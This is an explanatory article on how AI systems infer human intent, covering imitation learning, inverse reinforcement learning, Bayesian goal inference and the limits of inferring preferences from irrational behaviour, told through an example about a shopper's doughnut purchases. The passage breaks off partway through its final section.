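# How AI systems infer what people intend, and how human irrationality and emotion mislead them

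## What inferring intent means and why copying behaviour is not enough

Inferring intent means using a person's actions to work out what they are trying to achieve. AI researchers have studied this as a distinct problem since the late 1990s, mostly under the name inverse reinforcement learning, and engineers face it whenever a machine has to act for people or around them. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to merge into a crowded motorway. The car's software can learn from recordings of earlier merges how drivers trade speed against safety at that spot.

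An easier approach is to copy what people do without inferring their reasons, as much of current robotics does. This causes problems when circumstances change, as a simple household example shows.

### Three doughnuts

A household assistant program orders Ruth's groceries and can see what she buys. On each of the three evenings it has on record, she walked home from the station and bought one doughnut at the corner shop. The program now has to decide what to stock in her kitchen.

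A pure imitator treats the record as a list of situations, each paired with what Ruth did. For example, when she was on her way home in the evening and the shop was ahead, she bought a doughnut. The list contains no example of Ruth stocking a kitchen, so the imitator uses the closest example and orders one doughnut per evening. That is a reasonable answer if Ruth's life goes on as before.

A system that infers intent starts from the same purchases and looks for reasons that could explain them. If Ruth loves doughnuts, her kitchen should have doughnuts. If she buys them because she gets off the train hungry and finds nothing else open, it should have a quick dinner. If she is trying to cut down on sugar and failing every time she passes the shop window, it should have fruit and no doughnuts. If the doughnuts are for a neighbour, nothing in the kitchen needs to change.

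Suppose the shop then closes. The imitator's rule depends on that shop, so it may order doughnuts from somewhere else or order nothing, and the record supports neither choice. The inferrer can still use its guess about why Ruth bought doughnuts. If she was hungry, she still needs dinner, and if she loves doughnuts, she needs another baker. If she was struggling against sugar, the closure helps her and the assistant should not undo it. Suppose instead that Ruth moves, and her new walk home passes a sandwich bar as well as a doughnut shop. The imitator will probably go on ordering doughnuts. The inferrer can learn more about her motive from what she buys now, because hunger and a sweet tooth predict different purchases.

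An assistant that infers intent can still be wrong. Three evenings of observation are too few to establish which explanation is true, and an assistant that acts on the wrong one can do worse than one that only copies behaviour, for instance by buying fruit for someone who just likes doughnuts.

### Where imitation breaks

Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce people's actions without inferring why they took them. Its simplest form is behaviour cloning, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. Engineers collect demonstrations, each pairing a state (the situation at one moment) with the action the expert took there. They then choose a model, usually a neural network, and adjust it until its predicted actions match the demonstrated ones as closely as possible. The result is a policy, which specifies the action the system takes in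 every state, or the probability of each action it could take.

Copying behaviour works well when data are plentiful and new situations resemble the old ones. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) cite highway driving as a success, but add that when data are sparse or situations are unfamiliar, methods need stronger assumptions about what produces the behaviour.

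Unfamiliar situations are hard to avoid, because the copy's own errors create them. The builders of ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van in the late 1980s, noticed that human drivers rarely stray from the road, so recordings of their driving don't show how to get back onto it. A copy that drifts slightly has no examples of how to recover, so it drifts further. Researchers call this mismatch between the situations in training and those met in use distribution shift, or covariate shift.

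Suppose a system that copies an expert picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits. One mistake can put it in a state the expert never reached, and in the worst case every remaining step then goes wrong too. With up to T occasions for a first mistake in a task of T steps, and up to T wrong steps after it, the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε, compared with about Tε if errors stayed isolated. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from this bound and points to problems where the number of mistakes does grow with the square of T. For a 50-step task with an error rate of 1%, the expected number of mistakes is 0.5 if errors stay isolated and can be as high as 25 if they don't.

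Their remedy, DAgger, lets the copy act, records the states it gets into, has the expert name the right action for each, and retrains on all the data collected so far. Mistakes then grow roughly in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover from a slip within a few steps. But the expert has to remain available to label new states. Ruth would have to tell the assistant what she would have done in every odd situation it got into, and she presumably got an assistant to avoid that kind of work.

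For actions that vary continuously, such as the angle of a robot's joint, the worst case is harsher. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed systems in which disturbances die out by themselves and the expert behaves smoothly and predictably. Even there, the error of an equally smooth and predictable copy in use exceeds its training error by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Their simulations suggest that predicting several actions at a time and using more complex kinds of policy both help. They also prove that simple cloning does well if the demonstrations are spread widely enough. Still, a good score on the recordings is weak evidence that a copy will succeed in use. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states that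 the system will meet.

Robot arms provide the clearest measurements. Most recent ones run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements and learn largely by imitation. A common test is LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) took models that scored above 90% on this test and changed the scenes or instructions. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm reached for where the bottle usually stood and closed on air. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. Replacing the instruction with random letters hardly altered the movement. Success rates fell to zero under some of the changes.

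Newer models do better, though unevenly. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) reports a 99.4% success rate on the standard tasks for a model pretrained on about 2.5 million robot episodes. The rate was 94.6% under changes such as lighting, camera angle and wording, but fell to 32.7% when the objects moved to new places and 33.5% when the task itself changed. Those last two results were still the best of the twelve models compared. π0.5, a strong model from 2025, scored 28.2% and 25.3%. Scale and better data have gone a long way towards helping models handle changes in appearance, but have helped much less with changes in where things are and what someone wants done with them.

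In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) trained a small model to make a simulated arm grasp a named object among five. Each object appeared in three of five regions of the table during training and in the other two during testing, so the model had seen every object and every region, but not in those combinations. Success fell from 44% to 0%. The arm still grasped something in 31% of trials, but it ended up near the right object in only 2%, down from 100%. The model kept some of its grasping skill, but it had learnt to associate each word with where to go rather than with the object itself. In the hardest version of the task, with objects scattered at random over the whole table, the small model succeeded only 2% of the time even after 100,000 demonstrations, although a larger one improved slightly.

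These robot studies show that copying fails when the layout or the goal changes. They don't show whether inference would work better, because the robots received their goal in words and none of the comparisons included a system that infers reasons. The claim that inference would work better rests on an argument about what carries over from one situation to another.

### What carries over

The argument needs a few more terms. A reward function gives each situation or action a number for how much the person wants it. It is the usual formal stand-in for preferences. If R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, the value of a policy π from a starting state s₀ is the total reward it can expect to collect,

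V^π(s₀) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …],

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. States, actions, rewards, γ and the rules by which one state leads to the next together make up a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice.

Two invented reward functions for Ruth show the difference between a policy and the wants behind it.

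| | Doughnut | Sandwich | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth is hungry | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Ruth has a sweet tooth | 5 | 1 | 0 |

On the old walk home, the choice was a doughnut or nothing, and both versions of Ruth buy the doughnut, so their policies there are identical. On the new walk, which passes the sandwich bar, they choose differently. An assistant that has stored only the old policy cannot predict this, but one that has the right row of the table can predict Ruth's choice by finding the option with the larger number.

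Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who posed the problem in 1998, made this point more generally. According to Arora and Doshi, he argued that a slight change in the environment can make a learnt policy useless, but the reward function still applies and at most needs extending to the new states. Their survey also describes a well-known success in which researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight, then used the resulting reward function to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres.

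A reward function does not produce actions by itself. The process that leads from a person's reward function to a policy, whether rational or not, is called the planner. An ideal planner always returns the policy with the highest value, but Ruth's may not. Anyone inferring a reward function from a policy has to assume something about the planner, which is the starting point of AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023). The assistant needs a planner too, along with a decent model of how the world responds to its actions. Without that model, inferring a reward does not protect against compounding errors, since the negative result of Simchowitz and colleagues also covers inverse reinforcement learning that works from recordings alone.

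Everyday language also blurs several other concepts that need separate names. Ruth's intent is what she is trying to bring about by buying the doughnut, such as no longer being hungry. The actual result may be different, such as a spoiled dinner. A goal is an end point she can reach, such as having eaten before seven. A preference is a lasting comparison, such as liking sandwiches more than doughnuts. A belief is something she takes to be true, such as that nothing else is open. Beliefs belong with the planner because they affect how wants turn into actions. If Ruth learnt that the grocer stays open until nine, she might buy something else even though her preferences hadn't changed.

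### Where the idea came from

Economists tried to infer preferences from behaviour before AI researchers did. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer choice on what people buy, without measuring their inner satisfaction. If a shopper takes one basket of goods when another was affordable, the choice reveals a preference for the first basket, and a consistent shopper will not choose the second while both are affordable. This approach became known as revealed preference.

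Russell's 1998 proposal extended the idea to machines and to behaviour over time. The task is to find the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of what it does in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of its surroundings. This is called inverse reinforcement learning because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds good behaviour.

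Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, introduced the first methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour and met the first obstacle, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. They characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. These include even the function that assigns zero to everything, since every policy is then equally good. To choose among the candidates, they favoured reward functions that make the observed policy better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it does not guarantee finding what the person really wants.

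Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as an expert without necessarily recovering the expert's reward function. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for driving might be speed, distance to other cars and number of lane changes. The value of a policy is then the same weighted sum of the expected total of each feature. A learner that matches the expert's expected totals therefore earns the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. Their algorithm comes close to matching them in a small number of iterations.

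That is enough for a machine that will do the expert's job in the expert's surroundings, but it would not have been enough for Ruth's assistant. Once the corner shop has closed, the assistant may be unable to match every feature of her old evenings, so it has to identify which features mattered to her.

### Why an action may not show what a person wants

The early methods also took the quality of the behaviour for granted. Ng and Russell worked from optimal behaviour, and Abbeel and Ng from an expert who is trying to maximise a reward. A tired person walking past a doughnut shop is a less tidy source. At least five things can come between what she wants and what she does:

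- **Random slip:** Ruth points at the wrong tray, an error with no particular direction.
- **Systematic bias:** close to the counter she gives the next five minutes far more weight than she would on reflection, and she does so every evening.
- **Limited planning:** she never gets as far as remembering the soup in the fridge.
- **False belief:** she thinks the grocer has already shut.
- **Emotion:** after a bad day she buys for comfort what she would leave alone when calm.

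Several of these can affect a single purchase. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) discusses a case close to Ruth's, in which a walker sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. She did not foresee that the shop would tempt her once she was near it. Another walker with the same weakness foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the café to avoid the shop. An observer who assumes that both carry out sensible plans will conclude that the first prefers doughnuts, and may struggle to explain the second one's detour.

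Limited planning can mislead an observer just as badly. In a simulated driving task, Banerjee and colleagues show how a driver with a habit of ignoring ice steers straight across it and risks sliding into parked cars. The driver seems indifferent to the danger if an observer assumes full attention, but the driver actually planned the route without considering the ice.

With data from a hundred evenings, Ruth's slips at the counter would average out, but her mistake about the grocer's closing time would not. If that mistake led her to buy a hundred doughnuts, it would look to the assistant as if she loved doughnuts.

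## How to compute a likely goal from observed actions

To infer a person's goal from their actions, a program lists the goals the person might have, predicts what someone with each goal would do, and compares those predictions with what the person did. It then adjusts its confidence in each goal. Methods differ mainly in how they predict behaviour and in how they treat a goal whose prediction was wrong.

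### Keeping only the goals that fit

Early methods used logic. Henry Kautz and James Allen developed the best-known theory in the 1980s under the name plan recognition, and *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) gives a full account of it. The program has a library of plans and the steps in each. Kautz's example library has four plans: hiking (go to the woods), hunting (get a gun and go to the woods), robbing a bank (get a gun and go to the bank), and cashing a cheque (go to the bank).

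Suppose a man gets a gun. The program treats its library of plans as complete, so it infers that he is either hunting or robbing a bank. If he then goes to a bank, he could be carrying out one robbery or cashing a cheque on the way to a hunting trip. The program chooses the explanation with the fewest separate plans, so it infers that he is robbing the bank. When several explanations tie for the fewest plans, it infers only what they have in common.

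Suppose the man is a hunter who took a wrong turn and ended up at the bank. The program rules out hunting, his actual goal, and infers that he plans to rob the bank. If he turns around and drives to the woods, hunting becomes possible again, but only if he also had business at the bank, which he did not. Kautz limited the theory to people who carry out correct plans, so it doesn't account for wrong turns.

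Ruth's assistant would have the same trouble. Its library might include a plan for cutting down on sugar that contains no doughnuts. If Ruth points at the wrong tray and buys a doughnut, a strict recogniser, which keeps only the goals that fit every action, would rule out the sugar plan permanently, even if she chose only salads afterwards.

Kautz recognised that probability had an advantage over logic because it can account for some plans being more common than others. For example, far more people go to a bank to cash a cheque than to rob it. He still chose logic, partly because calculating probabilities over an unlimited number of possible plans was much harder.

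### Bayes' rule and the Boltzmann model

With probabilities, a program can lower its confidence in a goal without discarding it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

P(θ | s, a) ∝ P(a | s, θ) P(θ)

Here θ is a candidate goal or reward function, s is the situation and a is the action the person took. P(θ) is the prior, the probability the program assigns to θ before observing the action. P(a | s, θ) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with θ would take action a in situation s. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability the program assigns to θ after observing the action. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the program computes the right-hand side for every candidate, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. For several actions, it multiplies their likelihoods.

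The likelihood depends on the planner, the process that turns a person's wants into actions. Most methods assume Boltzmann rationality, which makes better options more likely without making them certain:

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(βQ_θ(s, a))

Q_θ(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect, according to θ, from taking action a in situation s and choosing well from then on. For a purchase with no later consequences, it is the reward for the item. Exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. Dividing each result by the sum of the results for all available actions turns them into probabilities.

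The rationality parameter β sets how consistently a person's choices follow value. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the best option becomes almost certain. Only differences in value matter, so if one option is better than another by d, the person is exp(βd) times as likely to choose it. The formula comes from physics, where it gives the probability that a system is in a state of a given energy, and β corresponds to the inverse of temperature.

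### Ruth's doughnuts in numbers

Suppose the corner shop also sells salad, and the assistant considers two reward functions for Ruth, which it thinks equally likely to begin with.

| | Reward for doughnut | Reward for salad | Chance of buying a doughnut if β = 1 | Chance if β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁: Ruth likes doughnuts | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| θ₂: Ruth prefers salad | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

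For θ₁ and β = 1, the chance of a doughnut is e² / (e² + e⁰), or 7.39 / 8.39, which is 0.88. For θ₂ it is e⁰ / (e⁰ + e¹), or 1 / 3.72, which is 0.27. After Ruth buys one doughnut, the probability of θ₁ is

(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27) ≈ 0.77.

Each further doughnut multiplies the odds of θ₁ by 0.88 / 0.27, or about 3.3. Three doughnuts multiply them by about 35, which raises the probability of θ₁ to 0.97.

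If the assistant assumes that β is 0.25, the same three doughnuts give θ₁ a probability of only 0.74. The lower β means that the assistant expects Ruth to choose more randomly, so it learns less from each choice.

If Ruth buys a salad on the fourth evening, the probability of θ₁ falls from 0.97 to 0.85 with β = 1, whereas the strict logical recogniser would have eliminated θ₁. The result also depends on the prior. If the assistant had started with only a 10% belief in θ₁, three doughnuts would have raised that to about 80%.

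The assistant can also use these probabilities to predict what Ruth will do next. It calculates the probability of each action under θ₁ and under θ₂, then averages the two, weighting θ₁ and θ₂ by their current probabilities. After three doughnuts, it assigns a probability of about 0.86 to a fourth. The same method works for a new shop if θ₁ and θ₂ include values for what that shop sells.

The assistant still needs a value for β. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, gave β its own prior and inferred it together with the reward function, which avoids setting β by hand. This doesn't help when the person's real reason is missing from the list. If Ruth buys the doughnuts for a neighbour, the assistant will still arrive at 0.97 for θ₁, because it compares only the reasons on its list.

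### Do people infer goals this way?

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared this kind of calculation with human judgement. Inverse planning means working out which goals and beliefs would have led a planning agent to act as observed. In their opening example, a woman walking down a street stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be erratic, may have changed her mind, or may have finished an errand such as posting a letter.

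Each explanation has its own model, and all three models use Bayes' rule and the Boltzmann model. The fixed-goal model treats every detour as random error. The changing-goal model allows the person to switch goals, and the subgoal model allows a stop before the final goal. A rule of thumb, included for comparison, uses only the latest movement and picks the goal that movement points towards.

The participants came from a volunteer pool at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the first experiment, 16 of them watched a dot, described to them as an alien, move through a simple maze with three marked goals and a wall. Each of the 99 clips paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and rated which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third experiment, 23 people watched up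 to four complete journeys and judged which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting place.

The table shows how closely each model's answers correlated with people's, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
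| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

Viewers took account of routes the alien could have taken but didn't. In some mazes, the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to goal B. When the alien went round the wall instead, viewers rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even at moments when its latest movement fitted both equally well. The rule of thumb didn't predict this because it leaves out the earlier part of the path.

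A goal with enough stops along the way can fit any path, so the subgoal model gives complicated goals a lower prior probability. It infers a stop only when the detour is long or when several journeys pass through the same place, and the viewers' judgements followed the same pattern.

In the first experiment, the changing-goal model matched people best with β = 2, and the fixed-goal model with β = 0.5. The fixed-goal model could not represent a change of mind, so it treated purposeful movements as mistakes. A low β can therefore mean either that a person is erratic or that the model's list of goals is too short.

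The results support inverse planning as an account of how people read simple movements. But the rule of thumb did almost as well in the first experiment, where a small number of clips accounted for most of the difference. The samples were small, and the experimenters told viewers that the aliens had goals. The correlations measure how closely the models agreed with viewers. They can't show that either would be right about a real person's goal, because the experimenters drew the paths themselves.

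### From a short list to a whole reward function

The first experiment had only three marked goals to choose from, but a driver who weighs time against fuel, safety and awkward turns could have any of infinitely many reward functions. Inverse reinforcement learning requires a way to search among these functions, and the main algorithms do this for different purposes.

Maximum-margin methods aim to make a machine perform as well as an expert. The algorithm of Abbeel and Ng does this by searching for the weight of each feature in the reward:

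1. Start with any policy and work out how much of each feature it can expect to collect.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is small enough, stop.
4. Otherwise, work out the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

Each new set of weights rewards something the expert achieves and the existing policies don't. When the algorithm stops, at least one policy in the collection is almost as good as the expert's.

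The method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* relies on widening the margin between the best action and the next best, but Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis pointed out that some problems have no such margin. When the expert is imperfect, matching their feature totals can require a mixture of policies. Many mixtures match equally well, and Abbeel and Ng's method has no principled way to choose among them.

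Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is meant for cases where the uncertainty itself matters. Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 paper, *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied Bayes' rule to whole reward functions, using the Boltzmann model for the likelihood. The example of Ruth's doughnuts does this with just two candidates. The prior can include general knowledge. For example, if the person is probably heading for a goal, the prior can favour reward functions in which a few states are worth a lot and the rest very little.

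With too many candidates to list, their algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a sample:

1. Pick a reward function at random and work out the best policy for it.
2. Change the reward function slightly, and update the best policy if the change affects it.
3. Compare the posterior probabilities of the old and new reward functions. Move to the new one if it is more probable. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio between the two.
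4. Repeat many times and keep a record of the reward functions visited.

The algorithm spends more time on more probable reward functions, so the record approximates the full posterior. To act, an assistant can average the recorded reward functions and follow the best policy for that average. Ramachandran and Amir proved that this policy minimises the expected loss. On randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states and imperfect simulated experts, their method recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis had less success with Ramachandran and Amir's original method, whose results depended heavily on the starting point and improved on it only slightly.

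Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning predicts whole sequences of actions, such as a driver's route. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noticed a flaw in applying the Boltzmann model to one action at a time. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share a first road. At the first junction, the model predicts that the driver is equally likely to take either road. It therefore gives the route with its own first road a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, although the driver has no reason to prefer it.

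Their solution applies the exponential formula to complete paths:

P(path) ∝ exp(total reward along the path)

All three routes now have a probability of one third. Many probability distributions over paths would match the average features of the observed journeys. The name comes from choosing the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preferences beyond those the features require.

The algorithm starts with a guess at the reward weights. It works backwards from the destination to get the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to see how often a driver would use each road. If the predicted journeys contain more left turns on average than the real ones, it lowers the weight on left turns. It keeps adjusting the weights until the averages match. When each action has only one possible outcome, as on a road map, the search cannot get stuck on a second-best answer.

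Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They gave the models the start and end of 7,403 trips that were not in the training data. The maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's real route. The figure was 77.7% for the best version of the one-action-at-a-time model, 75.3% for a maximum-margin method, and 72.4% for choosing the fastest route. The maximum-entropy model improved only slightly on the one-action model by this measure, but it also assigned the real routes a noticeably higher probability.

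The model can also infer an unknown destination by Bayes' rule. A destination becomes less likely when the driver's route so far is a poor way to reach it. In one example with five possible destinations, the driver headed west, which nearly ruled out the three in the east. The two in the west fit the route about equally well, so the model relied on how often drivers went to each.

### Ambiguity that remains when the person is perfectly rational

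The taxi driver's westward route could serve two goals equally well, and no algorithm can distinguish between goals that produce the same actions. This would be true even if people always chose perfectly and the program correctly assumed this. The ambiguity grows when the program lacks an accurate model of people's mistakes.

Ruth's old walk home has the same problem. A perfectly rational Ruth buys the doughnut whether she is hungry or has a sweet tooth, so the assistant learns nothing no matter how long it watches. With β = 1, it learns a little, because Ruth values the doughnut at 2 if she is hungry and 5 if she has a sweet tooth, so she would skip it more often when hungry. Seeing her buy three doughnuts raises the probability of a sweet tooth from 0.5 to 0.59. On the new walk, which passes the sandwich bar, seeing her buy one sandwich raises the probability of hunger from 0.5 to 0.98.

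Researchers call a reward function identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would be enough to determine it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes the remaining ambiguity as the set of changes to a reward function that leave the observed policy the same.

Rescaling is the simplest of these changes. If every reward doubles, a perfect planner still makes the same choices. Under the Boltzmann model, doubling every reward and halving β leaves the probability of each action unchanged, so an observer can infer only the product of the two from behaviour. This ambiguity doesn't matter when an assistant is choosing for Ruth alone, but it does if the assistant has to weigh her wants against someone else's.

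Potential shaping causes more trouble. It moves reward from one point in a sequence of actions to another. Suppose Ruth turns left at the station, reaches the shop and gets a reward of 2 for buying a doughnut. Another reward function gives her 2 for turning left, 0 for buying the doughnut and −2 for walking past the shop. Both give her a total of 2 if she buys the doughnut and 0 if she doesn't, so they lead to the same behaviour.

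Suppose roadworks change the streets so that turning left bypasses the shop and turning right leads to it. Under the true reward function, Ruth should now turn right. An assistant that learnt the wrong reward function would have predicted her old walks perfectly, but it would still expect her to turn left, which gets her no doughnut.

In general, shaping changes the reward for going from state s to state s′ by taking action a as follows:

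new reward = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ can assign any number to each state, and γ is the discount on later rewards. When the agent leaves a state, Φ takes away what it added when the agent entered, so the best policy stays the same.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method to separate the underlying reward from this shaping. It also works on large problems where the program doesn't know the rules of the environment in advance. It trains two neural networks against each other:

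1. A policy network acts in the environment.
2. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the policy's actions from the expert's.
3. The policy earns reward for actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's, and trains to earn more.
4. The cycle repeats until the discriminator can no longer tell them apart.

An ordinary discriminator would be useless as a reward function at that point, because it would rate every action as equally likely to come from either source. Fu and colleagues therefore built theirs from two parts, one for the reward and one for the shaping, and kept only the reward part after training. They also made the reward part depend only on the person's state, so it can reward Ruth for having a doughnut but not for turning left. They proved that this recovers the true reward, apart from a constant, when each action in a given state has only one possible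 outcome and the true reward also depends only on the state.

In simulated control tasks, the method imitated experts about as well as a leading method that learns only a policy, and did much better when the environment changed after training. The experts were programs trained on a known reward function, so the results show how well the method works with nearly ideal demonstrations.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains without such a restriction. They assumed that people follow a version of the Boltzmann model that allows for their own later randomness. In a problem with 100 states and four actions in each, the reward function consists of 400 numbers. The four action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so a complete record of behaviour supplies only 300 independent numbers and leaves 100 undetermined,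 one for each state.

They also showed where the freedom lies. Let v(s) be how well off the person is in state s, counting all the rewards still to come. For any choice of v, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy π:

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

The last term is the discounted average of v over the states the action might lead to. Behaviour determines π but not v, so it can't separate what a person enjoys now from what they expect to enjoy later.

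Varied environments help because the same reward function has to explain the person's choices in all of them. In the roadworks example, Ruth's first walk through the new streets would rule out the wrong reward function. Cao and colleagues proved that behavior in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward function up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for when two or three environments are enough. These results assume that the person's wants stay the same across environments.

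An observer may also be able to choose the environments in which a person acts. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the learner presents a person with a series of environments, such as differently arranged mazes. If it can present only a limited number, it can learn nearly as much as possible by choosing the most informative one each time. Ruth's assistant could put a sandwich and a doughnut in the kitchen and see which she eats.

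Some wants can't be inferred from a person's actions, even across varied environments. Ruth may love sunny evenings, but she can't cause them, so her choices don't show how much she values the sunshine itself. This is a problem only when an assistant controls something the person never could, because the person's past behaviour gives no evidence of what they would want done with it.

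## Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

Suppose Ruth's assistant knew what she would do in every possible shop, kitchen and street. It would still have to decide whether the doughnuts are something she wants or a mistake she keeps making. New streets helped in the roadworks example because the assistant already knew how Ruth turns her wants into actions. If it doesn't know that, it can't work out what she wants, however much of her behaviour it sees. The AI safety researchers Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

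### Any reward fits any behaviour

Their model describes a person as a pair (p, R), made up of a planner and a reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy π:

p(R) = π

p contains all of the person's skill, bias and short-sightedness. To find out what the person wants, an observer has to split π back into p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π perfectly and understands the environment, so watching the person for longer would add nothing.

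Their theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes two lines:

1. Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.
2. Then p(R) = π for every R.

Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. Ruth's purchases fit a love of doughnuts combined with good planning, or a wish to avoid sugar combined with planning that fails near shop windows. They even fit a love of opera combined with planning so bad that she ends up at the corner shop every time. The opera explanation is absurd only because of our beliefs about how badly people plan, which we can't get from her purchases.

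Bayes' rule shows where the belief enters. To get the probability of a policy given a reward function, the assistant has to average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

The calculations with β = 1 worked because they assigned all the probability in P(p) to a single planner, the Boltzmann one. Without a specified P(p), the left-hand side is undefined.

An assistant might hope to play safe and choose something that is tolerable whatever Ruth wants. There is a limit to how well this can work. Regret, in the technical sense, is the reward that a policy loses compared with the best available policy:

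Reg(π, R) = V*_R − V^π_R

Here π is the assistant's policy, V^π_R is the expected total reward from following π if R is Ruth's true reward function, and V*_R is the highest expected total reward of any policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, for every policy, some reward function gives the policy a regret of at least half the largest possible.

If a policy earns v under a reward function R, it earns −v under −R. Its regrets under R and −R therefore add up to the gap between what the best and worst policies earn under R, so at least one regret is half that gap or more. Choosing the R with the widest gap gives the bound.

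Suppose the assistant can stock either doughnuts or fruit, and Ruth values one at 1 and the other at −1. A wrong guess loses 2 compared with a right one. If the assistant tosses a coin, its expected loss is 1 whichever she prefers, and no strategy has a better worst case. This means that an assistant that assumes nothing about Ruth's planner has no basis for favouring either possibility, though the two need not be equally likely.

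Armstrong and Mindermann connect their theorem to David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case never establish what ought to be without a further premise. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies the same argument to other ways of training AI systems, including asking people which of two answers they prefer. It concludes that more data of this kind cannot close the gap between what people chose and what they ought to choose. Researchers could assume a framework for human values and use data to fill in the details, but the paper objects that treating values as a utility function is itself a normative commitment. This is a good objection to anyone who claims to have avoided such commitments, but it has less force against researchers who state theirs openly.

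### Why the simplest explanation may be absurd

Theorems like this one are called "no free lunch" results, because they show that a method can't learn without assumptions. They rarely matter in practice, because engineers can usually assume that simpler explanations are more likely. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue with any number, but the simplest rule gives 10. This preference for simplicity is called Occam's razor. Its most general formal version measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description of it, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity.

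Armstrong and Mindermann constructed three absurd pairs that are almost as short as any pair that fits the behaviour, so we can't assume that the opera story needs a much longer program than the truth about Ruth.

| Pair | Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Indifferent: returns π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and buys doughnuts automatically |
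| (p_g, R_π) | Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always makes the worst choice |

All three predict Ruth's behaviour perfectly, but they imply very different actions for her assistant. If her reward is always zero, every kitchen is equally good, and the assistant can stock anything or nothing. If she wants exactly what she does, it should help her go on as before, including pointing at the wrong tray, so it is back to imitating her. If she hates everything she does, it should stop her from doing any of it.

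The argument that these pairs are simple has three steps:

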